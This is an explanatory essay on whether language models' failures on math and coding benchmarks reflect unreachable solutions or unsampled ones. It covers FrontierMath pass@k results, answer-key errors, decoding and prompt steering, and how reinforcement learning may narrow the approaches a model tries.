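In October 2025, Epoch AI ran OpenAI's GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times. FrontierMath is a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI used the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, which range from undergraduate questions to exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student. The answers are typically large whole numbers or complicated expressions, so lucky guesses are very unlikely. Each attempt could use up to a million tokens.

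| Runs | Share of problems solved at least once | Problems solved | Gain from the last doubling (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 85 | |
| 2 | 35% | 101 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 39% | 114 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 43% | 123 | 3.3 |
| 16 | 45% | 130 | 2.1 |
| 32 | 46% | 134 | 1.5 |

The gain shrank by about one point with each doubling. Epoch AI extrapolated this trend to a gain of half a point at 64 runs and none after that, and concluded that GPT-5 would probably level off below 50% no matter how many times it ran.

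Gains have to shrink eventually because the share solved can't exceed 100%, so the speed of the decline is better evidence. Under the power laws that Brown and colleagues found on other benchmarks, each doubling removes the same fraction of the problems still unsolved. Here the first doubling removed about 8% and the last under 3%. This suggests that GPT-5 had almost no chance, or none, of being marked correct on some problems.

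The data don't show where the curve stops rising, though. On average, each new run solves fewer new problems than the run before, so each doubling of the number of runs can add at most twice as much as the previous doubling. That allows up to three points from runs 33 to 64 and up to six more from runs 65 to 128. Epoch AI acknowledges that the curve might keep rising very slowly without limit.

As a check, Epoch AI drew ten problems at random from those that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. All 1,000 attempts failed. It is therefore unlikely that GPT-5 could solve most of the unsolved problems with 100 more attempts each, but ten problems are too few to rule out that it could solve a smaller share. If it could solve a quarter of the 125 unsolved problems this way, a random ten would still include none of them about 5% of the time.

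Very hard problems could also have remained unsolved in the check. If all ten had been like Epoch AI's ten-step example, which needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, each would have had a 38% chance of remaining unsolved after the extra 1,000 attempts.

In other cases, extra samples have found solutions. On competition problems with a difficulty rating of 6 or 7, Epoch AI found that GPT-5 scored above 67% on a single attempt and solved every problem at least once in four attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4, a separate set of research-level problems. Each run solved six problems, four of which both solved, for a total of eight. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports ten extra runs of GPT-5.4 on the same tier. One run solved a problem that no model had solved before, and anyone who saw only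 the other nine might have thought the problem was out of reach.

For the October study, Epoch AI also pooled GPT-5's runs with 95 runs of other models. Together, these runs solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%, at least once. Epoch AI sorted the runs into six groups, mostly by model, and found that 140 of the 165 solved problems had a solution in at least two groups. GPT-5's 32 runs added only one problem that no other run had solved. Epoch AI infers that models from different developers have similar skills. But OpenAI's models supplied more than half the runs, and models with different approaches would also solve many of the same problems if some problems were easier than others.

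ChatGPT Agent was the exception, solving 14 problems that no other model solved. It was also the only model that could search the web, and some FrontierMath problems require adapting an obscure result from the literature. A search tool can make such a solution fairly easy to find when it would otherwise be unreachable. GPT-5.4 Pro later solved a Tier 4 problem, apparently with help from a 2011 preprint that the problem's author had not known about, according to a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI.

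Epoch AI estimated that all these models together would level off below 70% however often they ran. It started from 57% and added about seven points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, assuming the two would solve entirely different problems. It then added six points for further runs of everything else, a figure it describes as an assumption made to reach a single number.

More computing has also helped on problems that require a full proof. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, a system built on the same model, solved nine for $1,888. ProofCouncil therefore solved at least two of the three problems Astra missed, though the gain may come from how it organises the work as well as from extra attempts.

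A model can also succeed from memory if a problem or its solution was in its training data. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to all the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and most of their solutions. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro scored higher in Tiers 1 to 3 on problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the rest (52% against 42%), but lower on such problems in Tier 4 (25% against 55%). Neither difference was statistically significant, so there is no sign here that access to the solutions explains the results.

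### Checking the answer key

A wrong answer key can make a solution look unreachable even when the model finds it. The checker rejects every correct attempt, so pass@k stays at zero regardless of the number of samples. Because these attempts agree with one another, the model also appears to be repeating a single mistaken line of reasoning.

In October 2025, Epoch AI allowed for this by assuming that 10% of the problems were faulty, up from the 7% it estimated when it released the benchmark. With 70% of problems within reach, that left about 20% that were probably out of reach for the models of the time.

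The real share of faulty problems was about four times as high, at 42% (147 of the original 350). In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* replaced the old version in June. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and removed five. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed seven.

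After the corrections, GPT-5.4 Pro's score rose from 50% to 82% on Tiers 1 to 3 and from 38% to 59% on Tier 4, according to The Aggregate Digest (2026), a newsletter that tracks benchmark results.

These figures suggest that correct answers got no credit on most of the faulty problems. About 43% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 had errors. If GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 82% of the sound problems and got no credit on the faulty ones, it would have scored 47% on the old version, close to its actual score of 50%.

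In October 2025, the share of problems that no model had solved was also 43%. The faulty problems and the unsolved ones are unlikely to match exactly, since a model can make the same mistake as the answer key and get credit for it. In the extreme case where no model could get credit on any faulty problem, GPT-5's 32 runs would have solved about 80% of the sound problems, and each doubling of the number of runs would have solved between 12% and 20% of the sound problems still unsolved. Most of the levelling-off would then have come from faults in the benchmark rather than from GPT-5.

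The errors also weaken the check on ten problems. If they were as common among the unsolved problems as in the whole benchmark, the chance that all ten were error-free would be under half a percent. GPT-5 may have made hundreds of attempts at questions it could not get right.

Besides wrong keys, Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* describes ambiguous questions, where the key accepts only one of several reasonable readings, and grading faults, as when a program accepts "4" but rejects "$4.00". In January 2026, Epoch AI found a fault in its grader for one FrontierMath Tier 4 problem, according to the changelog of its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Regrading the old answers showed that GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and three settings of GPT-5.2 had solved the problem.

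Researchers can automate part of the search for faulty questions. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025), the paper behind the Stanford post, uses statistical methods to flag suspicious questions, which a language model reviews before human experts do. Across nine widely used benchmarks, at best 84% of the flagged questions were flawed, so people still have to check them. A simpler first step is to look at the rejected answers. If dozens of attempts reach the same answer by different routes and it differs from the key, someone should check the key before concluding anything about the model.

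Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led on the corrected problems in June, scoring 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported that the new model scored 98% on Tier 4.

By then, each problem in Tier 4 had been solved by at least one model, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). GPT-6 Astra solved the last one. The mathematician who wrote that problem, Jay Pantone, found the solution close to his own, whereas earlier models had tended to take numerical shortcuts. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, models had solved only three of its problems, and Epoch AI wrote that some might remain unsolved by AI for decades. Part of the change came from the audit, which removed seven problems, but much of it came from newer models. A claim that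 a solution is unreachable should therefore name the model and the date.

Formal proofs can be checked without an answer key. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests whether AI systems can prove or disprove 68 open conjectures in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four systems solved none. A wrong answer key can't explain those failures, although a mistake in translating a conjecture into Lean could change the question. The results also don't show what a larger budget would achieve, and researchers have no known solution to give as a hint or to score.

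### Changing the decoding rule or the internal state

A model might also keep missing a solution because of how it samples tokens. In *Hard or Just Unreached?*, Zhou, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this on four open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, using 1,000 problems each from GSM8K, MATH and MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. Each model made six ordinary attempts per problem, at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9. All six attempts failed on 5% to 8% of the GSM8K problems, 29% to 44% of the MATH problems and 25% to 34% of the MMLU-Pro questions.

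The models then made six attempts with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Zhou and colleagues left one attempt unmodified and changed a single activation in each of the other five. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer of the network computes for a token. Before the model wrote anything, they replaced the activation of the prompt's last token at layer 26 with zeros, one of two kinds of random numbers, the original numbers in shuffled order, or the activation of the marker that opens every text.

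The last token's activation determines how the answer begins, so each replacement can start the model on a different path. Zhou and colleagues traced the effect in only one model, Qwen-2.5-3B, where the difference between the altered and unaltered activations kept growing through the later layers up to the final one.

Together, the six runs solved between 10% and 29% of the problems that the ordinary samples had missed. Greedy decoding alone solved at most 9%.

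One of these problems asks how many ways five blue plates, two red, two green and one orange can be arranged around a circular table without the two green ones side by side. If plates of the same colour are identical and rotations don't count as different, there are 756 arrangements. The green plates are side by side in 168 of them, which leaves 588. Qwen-2.5-3B got this wrong in all six samples, but greedy decoding gave 588, and so did a run with random numbers. In the run with zeros, the model treated every plate as different and answered 282,240.

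Greedy decoding found this solution without any change to the model. A top-p cut-off never removes the most probable token, so any of the six ordinary samples could have produced it too. The solution was therefore unsampled rather than unreachable.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the six samples' failures on the recovered problems to a form of repetition. They say the wording of such a problem allows two readings, and that all six samples follow the wrong one while one of the other runs follows the right one. For the plates problem, however, they report only that the six sampled answers were wrong, which doesn't show that the samples shared a reading.

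The larger weakness is that Zhou and colleagues didn't report how the altered runs compare with further ordinary samples. Six failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 39%, so another six ordinary samples would also solve some of the missed problems. The altered runs reveal something special only if they solve more than those samples would. Their figures show the number of unsolved problems still falling at the sixth sample, although they argue that it had levelled off by then and that extra samples had stopped helping. For another experiment they drew up to nine samples per problem, and the table shows what the seventh and eighth samples added for the two Llama models in mathematics.

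| Model and benchmark | Problems that six samples missed | Two more samples solved | Greedy and two altered runs solved | Greedy and five altered runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 83 | 8 | 12 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 51 | 9 | 7 | 10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 287 | 18 | 24 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 291 | 21 | 22 | 30 |

Across the four rows, the two extra samples solved an average of 28 problems each, and the six other runs solved 17 each. This comparison favours the two samples because later attempts always add less. But if the number of unsolved MATH problems had kept falling as it did between the third and eighth samples, six more samples would have solved about 50 problems for each Llama model, more than greedy decoding and the five altered runs did. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, Zhou and colleagues found that nine ordinary samples were the best use of nine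 runs.

Their closest test of this swaps one ordinary sample for one altered run, in which the average activation over the prompt replaces the last token's. Averaged over every model, benchmark and total budget from two to nine runs, the swap solved 1.66 more problems per 1,000. All four models gained on MMLU-Pro, by 4.4 to 7.0 problems per 1,000. Those gains account for the whole average, so the eight comparisons in mathematics showed no overall gain.

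Guessing probably explains some of the gains on MMLU-Pro. With ten options, six random guesses include the right one 47% of the time. Any change that makes a model's answers more varied will therefore produce correct answers to some multiple-choice questions it had missed, even if the reasoning is no better.

Another recovered problem probably has a faulty answer key. In this GSM8K question, two workers earn between $10 and $12 an hour, and one will earn $1.50 more than the other. The key gives the difference between their hourly wages as $20. Two altered runs also answered $20, so the study counted the problem as one the model could solve.

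The way a model chooses its tokens affects what it misses. In a smaller test on GSM8K, Qwen-2.5-3B failed to solve 67 problems in four samples each at temperature 0.7, and 82 at temperature 0.3.

In their discussion, Zhou and colleagues describe replacing activations as an intervention, not a decoding method. They claim only that an edited version of the model solves the recovered problems, not that these problems are "truly easy" or that the unmodified model would solve them in ordinary use. Elsewhere they go further, writing that some problems which training pipelines discard as unsolvable are "actually solvable" by the model. The evidence supports a simpler warning, that six failed attempts are too few to label a problem too hard for a model. Developers often use such labels to choose training problems.

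### Scoring a known solution

If someone already has a correct solution, researchers can measure how probable it is without waiting for the model to write it. They give the model the solution one token at a time, record the probability of each token, and add up the logarithms:

log P(y | x) = Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where x is the problem and y is the solution. This probability is a lower limit on the model's chance of solving the problem, because that chance also includes every other correct text. If one particular proof has a probability of 1 in 5,000, then 10,000 samples will contain that exact proof about 86% of the time.

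Real solutions almost never score that high, because a model is very unlikely to write any particular long text, even if it solves the problem on every attempt using different wording. A tiny probability for one written solution is therefore no evidence that the model can't reach the answer.

The probabilities of single tokens are more informative. Suppose the model assigns a high probability to every step of a proof except a phrase that introduces an unexpected substitution, which has a probability of 1 in 50,000. The substitution would be a good candidate for the idea missing from the model's attempts. To check whether the idea is improbable or only that wording of it, researchers could reword the step several ways and score each version. They would also have to check whether a top-p threshold removes the phrase entirely.

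*Cognitive Training for Language Models* (2026) notes that a well-trained model can give correct solutions a higher probability than incorrect ones and still fail to write a correct one. This can happen when there are far more incorrect solutions. If one correct solution is 100,000 times as probable as any single wrong one, but there are a billion wrong ones, the model writes the correct solution about once in 10,000 attempts. Its preference for the correct solution could guide a search or help pick out a good attempt, but it doesn't mean that a hundred samples would be enough to find one.

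*Inside-Out* (2025) found an extreme gap of this kind on factual questions. In some cases a model failed to give the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but a score computed from its internal activations ranked that answer above every wrong candidate. This knowledge didn't show in the answer's plain probability, as one would expect, because a highly probable answer would have appeared in the 1,000 attempts. These were short facts, which a model can recognise whole, whereas a model that could recognise a finished proof would still have to find each of its steps.

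### Supplying the key idea

The same probabilities can show how much a hint helps. *Cognitive Training for Language Models* measures how far extra information h makes a reference solution less surprising to the model, which amounts to

log P(y | x, h) − log P(y | x).

With base-2 logarithms, a difference of 10 means the hint made the solution about 1,000 times as probable. Part of that increase may come from words the hint and the solution share, so the more direct test is to give the model the hint and count how often it succeeds.

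One FrontierMath Tier 4 problem suggests what a useful hint might look like. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that one unsolved problem's author thought models got it wrong because they made a plausible assumption and never tried to prove it. He had to attempt that proof in his own research, where the truth turned out to be more subtle. Asking a model to prove the assumption, without telling it that anything is wrong, would test his explanation. If the model then solved the problem, it already had the necessary skills and had failed because of its habit of leaving the assumption unproved. If it still failed, it might have missed the subtlety or been unable to complete the rest of the argument.

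## Whether steering towards other approaches recovers missed solutions

Unlike a hint, steering only pushes a model's attempts away from their usual approach, without naming the one that works. If repetition causes the failures, steered attempts should solve more problems than the same number of ordinary samples. In mathematics, steering by altering a model's activations did not solve more, but other methods change only the prompt or the steps the model continues from.

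What steering can achieve depends on two quantities. Let wᵢ be the share of attempts that use approach i, and sᵢ the share of those attempts that succeed. The chance that a single attempt succeeds is then

p = Σᵢ wᵢ sᵢ.

Steering changes how often the model tries each approach (w) but not how often each approach succeeds (s), which depends on how well the model carries it out. In the earlier example, where p = 1%, the model succeeds half the time with one approach, say geometry, but tries it in only 2% of its attempts. Sixteen attempts solve the problem about 15% of the time. If steering splits the attempts evenly between geometry and an approach that always fails, p rises to 25% and 16 attempts solve the problem 99% of the time. But if only one geometry attempt in a thousand succeeds, the same steering raises p to just 0.05%, and 16 attempts will almost always fail. Steering can also lower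 p by moving attempts away from the approach the model handles best.

### Joining steps from different chains

Thought Space Explorer, the method Zhang and colleagues propose for blind spots, starts from reasoning chains the model has already written. In their experiments, the model wrote five chains of five steps for each question. The method picks a key step in each chain, one with a large influence on the result. With an open model, it can estimate this influence from gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an internal value changes slightly. With a closed model, it prompts the model to identify the steps that matter.

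The model then reads key steps from two chains and writes a new step that combines them. The method attaches this step to one of the existing steps, and the model continues from there to make a new chain. To choose the final answer, the method either weights each chain's contribution or has the model score the chains for coherence and confidence.

The clearest test was the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one chain might get stuck after 13 − 9 = 4 and another after 10 − 4 = 6. Combining the two results gives 4 × 6 = 24. The table shows the share of puzzles each method solved, then the share solved by versions of Thought Space Explorer with one part replaced.

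| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| One chain | 13.3% | 1.33% |
| Five chains with a majority vote | 46.7% | 5.33% |
| Tree search | 52.7% | 8.00% |
| RATT (tree search with Wikipedia) | 41.3% | 8.67% |
| Thought Space Explorer | 74.0% | 18.75% |
| Same, joining steps picked at random | 51.5% | 3.95% |
| Same, attaching the new step at random | 62.8% | 9.52% |
| Same, choosing the answer by majority vote | 46.7% | 10.0% |
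| Same, using only the new chains | 64.0% | 18.06% |

These are large gains, but no baseline used the same amount of computation as Thought Space Explorer. Zhang and colleagues set every method to a depth of five steps, and the baselines also worked with five chains or five candidates at a time. Thought Space Explorer starts with the five chains that the voting baseline uses, then uses more computation to choose steps, join them, write new chains and judge the results. The published version of March 2026 reports that the method has a better trade-off between effectiveness and efficiency than the baselines, but the Game of 24 figures come from the preprint, which doesn't include such a comparison.

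The preprint's other figures allow a rough estimate of how many puzzles more ordinary chains would have solved. GPT-4o-mini's five original chains included a correct answer on 50.7% of the puzzles. If every puzzle were equally hard, five more ordinary chains would have raised this to about 76%, only slightly below the 79.4% that the original and new chains reached together. Ten ordinary chains would solve fewer than 76% if some puzzles were much harder than others, so the method may have a real advantage, but only a run with ten ordinary chains could establish it. For Llama, a single chain solved 1.33% of the puzzles, which implies about 13% for ten chains, well below the method's 18.75%. But 1.33% is probably two puzzles out of 150, too few for a reliable estimate.

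Zhang and colleagues infer that the new chains explore different approaches because only 35.3% of the puzzles were solved by both the original and the new chains. If success in the two groups were independent, the expected overlap would be 50.7% × 64.0%, or about 32%. Five fresh samples could therefore produce a similar overlap without exploring any new approaches.

Joining random steps is the closest thing in the table to a control for the amount of computing, because it also produces new steps and chains. It solved 51.5% of problems with GPT-4o-mini, about five points more than voting, but did slightly worse than voting with Llama. New combinations alone therefore add little, and the choice of steps matters much more. Choosing steps may help by finding those that already lead towards a correct answer, as tree search does, rather than by leading the model to a different approach.

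The published ablation overstates the gain from random joining on GPT-4o-mini. Its baseline, labelled "Original", is supposed to be the five-chain method, but the figure given is 13.3%, the score for one chain, so random joining appears to add 38 points. The Llama column correctly uses the five-chain score of 5.33%.

The score also depends on how the final answer is chosen. With a majority vote, GPT-4o-mini scored 46.7%, the same as with a vote among the five original chains. Either the new chains did not improve the majority vote or the table repeats the baseline. A fair comparison would therefore also let the model judge the ordinary chains, although this could have scored at most four points higher than the vote among the original five.

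None of these experiments measures repetition. Zhang and colleagues don't count how many approaches the original chains used, or check whether the failed chains shared one. In their case study, the question is why children should learn mathematics. Both original chains mention academic success and careers. The new chain adds memory skills and preparation for a digital world, but three of its five points, on careers, academic success and foundational skills, were already in the original chains.

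Both models date from July 2024 and answer without extended reasoning. A newer reasoning model can try and check several combinations of numbers within one chain, so it has less need for a separate procedure that joins chains.

### Changing the prompt

A simpler way to steer a model is to change the prompt from one sample to the next. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diversified Sampling Improves Scaling LLM inference*, compared several ways of doing this against ordinary sampling, using ten solutions per problem. They scored each method by pass@10, so the results don't depend on how well the method selects an answer.

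Some changes to the prompt don't depend on the problem. The software may add a randomly chosen role description, such as an innovator or a builder, or a general instruction, such as to write short and clear code. It may instead add lines from Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky". For changes that do depend on the problem, a model may restate the question, translate it into another language and back, or write a short idea for solving it, which then goes into the prompt.

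The largest gains were on APPS, a benchmark of programming problems with hidden tests. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, solved 20.5% of 200 APPS problems with the plain prompt, 31.5% with varied roles, 30.5% with varied instructions and 31.0% with nonsense verse. (These figures come from a table labelled HumanEval, a different benchmark, but they match the gains reported for APPS.) Restating the question did slightly better than these three methods, and the best combinations of methods reached about 36%.

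Adding verse to the prompt is the most informative of these changes because verse can't reveal the solution to a programming problem. If the model then finds a solution it had missed, it already had what it needed, as the repetition explanation predicts. But the verse may not have changed the model's approach. Wang and colleagues measured the similarity of the solutions by words, characters and embeddings, which mostly capture surface diversity. With verse in the prompt, the solutions were slightly less similar in wording, but their embedding similarity did not fall (0.9967, against 0.9964 without verse).

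Temperature explains much of the gain. The comparisons above used a temperature of 0.6 for code and 0.2 for mathematics, and at 0.2 ten samples from one prompt are often nearly the same. Wang and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 1.2 on APPS and compared the best result for each method. Sampling with varied roles solved 15.9% more problems than ordinary sampling, compared with 53.7% more at the default temperature. Both figures are relative, so a rise from 20% to 30% of problems counts as a gain of 50%. Adding ideas from a second model improved the best result with roles by another 8.6%.

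The gains were also smaller for GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model. On APPS, the role, instruction and verse methods improved its results by at most 11.6%, the same gain as from restating the question. On HumanEval, a set of shorter Python tasks, adding ideas improved GPT-3.5-turbo's results by 15.4% and GPT-4o-mini's by 4.3%. A stronger model has fewer problems left to recover, and the remaining ones may be harder.

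The methods that add ideas do not isolate the effect of steering. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the ideas often came from GPT-4o-mini, so some of the gain may reflect the stronger model's knowledge. Each solution also needed an extra model call. Wang and colleagues matched the number of tokens when comparing this method with a debate between two models, but matched only the number of solutions when comparing it with ordinary sampling. Lucky guesses may also explain part of these methods' gains on MMLU-Pro, as with the altered activations.

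### When varied wording helps

Wang and colleagues also prove that varying the prompt reduces the chance that every attempt fails, by a factor that grows with the number of attempts. The proof assumes that the altered prompts differ in how often they succeed, and that on average they do about as well as the original when the model uses a single prompt for all its attempts.

Varying the wording of a problem between attempts helps because a single wording may never lead to a solution. Suppose half the possible wordings never do, and the other half succeed 20% of the time. Ten attempts with one randomly chosen wording will solve the problem about 45% of the time, compared with about 65% if each attempt uses a fresh random wording and so has an average success rate of 10%.

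But if the original wording succeeds 10% of the time, ten samples from it also solve the problem 65% of the time, so varying the wording gains nothing. For a given problem, random wordings beat the original only if their average success rate is higher. The gain in the theorem comes from spreading the risk of an unlucky wording over many problems, so it doesn't require the model to repeat itself.

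Dalal, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLM Inconsistency to Boost Pass@k Performance*, measured how much a task's wording affects the success rates of two reasoning models from early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. For each model, they chose one programming task and one cybersecurity task that the model sometimes solved. The model then rewrote each task in 30 ways, changing the story, terminology and variable names but not the underlying problem. One programming task changed from tiling a royal causeway to painting a spaceship. Experts removed versions that were easier or harder than the original. The models attempted each remaining version 50 times, and success rates varied more between versions than chance would explain (p < 0.0005 in all four cases).

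Dalal and colleagues added hints to 25 versions of one programming task to judge the size of this effect. The average success rate was 60% without a hint, 68% with a one-sentence hint and 87% with step-by-step guidance. Some versions without a hint had higher success rates than others with one, so changing the story around a task can affect a model's success more than adding a small hint. The underlying task was the same in every version, so missing knowledge can't explain why some had lower scores.

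The Variator agent uses this variation by having the model rewrite a task k times and submitting one solution to each version. The baseline, Repeater, submits k solutions to the original. Variator solved more tasks than Repeater on a selection from APPS, although the models may have seen the original tasks in training, which would favour Repeater. It also solved significantly more on a private set built from rewritten tasks, where the original wording no longer had that advantage. Both agents submit the same number of solutions, but Variator also has to write the new versions.

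Dalal and colleagues explain why rewriting a task should help most when the task is hard. If a model succeeds 2% of the time with the original wording, a new wording can't do much worse but could do much better. If the new wordings average 4%, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts rises from 18% to 34%. If the model succeeds 98% of the time with the original, new wordings will tend to be harder, but ten attempts will still almost always include a success. The same reasoning applies to missed solutions, because a problem the model has failed many times is more likely than average to have an unlucky wording.

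However, Dalal and colleagues measured the effect of wording only on tasks the models sometimes solved. The effect also has several possible causes. A new story could prompt a different algorithm, make a condition easier to notice or stop the model from confusing the task with a familiar one. Researchers would have to group the solutions by approach to find out which.

### Sets with more or fewer approaches

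Lee and colleagues controlled the number of approaches directly. GPT-5.2 had written short plans for their 469 problems with several workable approaches, and a smaller model wrote solutions to each problem by following each plan. Lee and colleagues then built sets of 4, 8 or 16 solutions, drawn equally from one, two or four plans. Individual solutions were equally likely to be correct on average in every kind of set, so any advantage had to come from the mix of plans.

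The table shows how often a set contained at least one correct solution. GPT-5.2 wrote the plans for the first three rows, and GPT-4o-mini wrote its own for the last row, following GuidedSampling. In this method by Handa and colleagues, a model first lists ideas for solving a problem and then writes solutions based on each idea.

| Model | 4 solutions, 4 plans | 8 solutions, 1 plan | 8 solutions, 4 plans | 16 solutions, 1 plan | 16 solutions, 4 plans |
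|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 71.9% | 75.3% | 80.3% | 81.7% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61.5% | 61.7% | 70.4% | 69.3% | 77.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.7% | 79.5% | 85.3% | 83.9% | 89.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, own plans | 77.6% | 80.5% | 83.0% | 84.6% | 86.7% |

For Llama and for GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5.2's plans, using four plans instead of one helped about as much as doubling the number of solutions. With 16 solutions, going from one plan to four added 2.1 points when GPT-4o-mini wrote its own plans, compared with 5.3 points when it used GPT-5.2's. Some of the larger gain probably came from ideas that GPT-4o-mini would not have proposed itself.

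Varying the plans also helped when the method had to return one answer. For Llama with 16 solutions, majority-vote accuracy rose from 45.0% with one plan to 57.4% with four, a larger gain than in pass@16. This fits the non-recognition explanation, since different plans tend to produce different wrong answers.

These figures don't show that steering beats ordinary sampling, because the experiment chose a plan at random for each one-plan set and made every solution follow it, even if the plan suited the model badly. Suppose there are two plans, and a model succeeds 40% of the time with one and never with the other. If all 16 solutions follow one randomly chosen plan, there is at least a 50% chance that all 16 fail. If eight follow each plan, there is a 98% chance that at least one succeeds. But an unsteered model might choose the plan that works in most of its attempts and do just as well.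 A direct test of repetition would need another set of 16 solutions written without an assigned plan.

The choice of problems also favoured mixing approaches. Lee and colleagues screened for problems with several workable approaches and removed any that Qwen3-4B solved in fewer than a fifth of 16 attempts. The experiment therefore shows that mixing approaches helps when several of them are within the model's reach, but not how often that is the case for problems a model always fails.

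### When the model can carry out another approach

To study that condition, Lee and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-4B to write three solutions in one response. The "approach" version was trained on examples that solved each problem in three different ways. The "format" version was trained on examples that used one approach per problem, written as numbered steps, as compact equations and as a detailed explanation. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, wrote both sets of examples, which covered the same problems. When asked for a single solution, the two versions were about equally accurate (69.0% for approach and 68.3% for format), so neither was much better than the other at mathematics in general.

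When each version wrote three solutions to each OlympiadBench problem, 67.6% of the approach version's solutions were correct, compared with 55.5% of the format version's. The share of problems with at least one correct solution is more relevant to missed solutions, and it differed by only four points (69.8% against 65.8%). Most of the improvement therefore came from writing more correct solutions to problems that the format version could already solve. On the AIME competition problems, the approach version's average was slightly higher, but it solved fewer problems at least once (56.7% against 58.3%).

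The approach version's three solutions were nearly always either all correct or all wrong. It wrote them in sequence, so the later ones may have followed the first one's answer. If so, three approaches in one response are less useful than three approaches in separate samples, where an early mistake can't influence the rest.

The gains were concentrated on problems with several workable approaches, and among these they were larger on harder problems. The hardest group contained problems that Qwen3-4B had failed in all eight attempts with its thinking mode off. Of the problems tested, these are the closest to the ones the repetition explanation is about, and the larger gains on them support it, although eight failures are still compatible with a success rate of 31%.

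The original experiment tested Qwen3-4B on problems that Qwen3-4B had also selected, so the model could already carry out every alternative approach. To separate selection from testing, Lee and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, to look for problems with several approaches. This added 30 problems whose alternative approaches worked for GPT-5.4-mini but mostly not for Qwen3-4B. The table shows how much more accurate the approach version was than the format version on each kind of problem.

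| Problems | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B can carry out the alternatives | 11.7 | 7.3 to 16.1 |
| Only the stronger model can | 3.5 | −0.4 to 7.5 |

The difference of about eight points is probably too large to be chance. But the second group is small, and GPT-5.4-mini tried each approach only once, so some approaches marked as unworkable may actually work, even for that model.

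The first row supports the repetition explanation. Both versions could solve the problems by other approaches, and the one trained to try them did better, so a model's usual choice of approach makes it miss problems it could have solved. The second row supports the inability explanation, because trying other approaches helps little when the model can't carry them out. In the formula, the training changed w in both cases, but only in the first was s large enough for the change to make much difference.

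Both explanations can therefore apply to the same model, and even to the same problem. A model may keep using algebra out of habit, and still fail after being steered towards geometry because it makes too many mistakes there. A researcher who looked only at the final score would then wrongly conclude that the model had not been repeating itself.

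## Whether reinforcement learning narrows what a model can reach

Training a model on several worked solutions per problem can widen the range of approaches it tries. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes the model's own successful attempts at checkable problems more likely, without giving it worked solutions. Researchers disagree about whether this helps the model find new solutions or makes it repeat the ones it already finds.

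### How rewarding correct answers could narrow the range

In GRPO, a widely used form of RLVR, the model writes a group of attempts at each training problem, often eight. A checker gives each attempt a reward r of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The method then gives each attempt a weight,

A = (r − r̄) / σ,

where r̄ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive weight and lowers the probability of the others. If two of eight attempts succeed, each correct attempt gets a weight of about 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

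This rule treats all correct approaches alike, but an approach earns a reward only when the model happens to use it. Suppose that on one problem the model succeeds by algebra in 20% of its attempts, succeeds by geometry in 1%, and otherwise fails. A group of eight attempts includes a success by algebra 83% of the time and one by geometry only 8% of the time.

In a simplified calculation, algebra, geometry and failure are three options, each with a score that softmax turns into a probability, and training follows the average effect of the rewards. The score of each correct option then rises in proportion to its probability, so algebra's score initially rises 20 times as fast as geometry's. At first both approaches become more likely and failure less likely, and geometry has risen to 1.3% when algebra reaches 61%. Geometry then declines, falling to 0.5% by the time algebra reaches 96%.

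Training has raised the model's chance of solving this problem from 21% to 96%. Any loss comes on other problems, because the same network handles them all. If training has made the model more likely to start with algebra everywhere, it is less likely to solve a problem where only geometry works. We can't determine the size of this effect by arithmetic.

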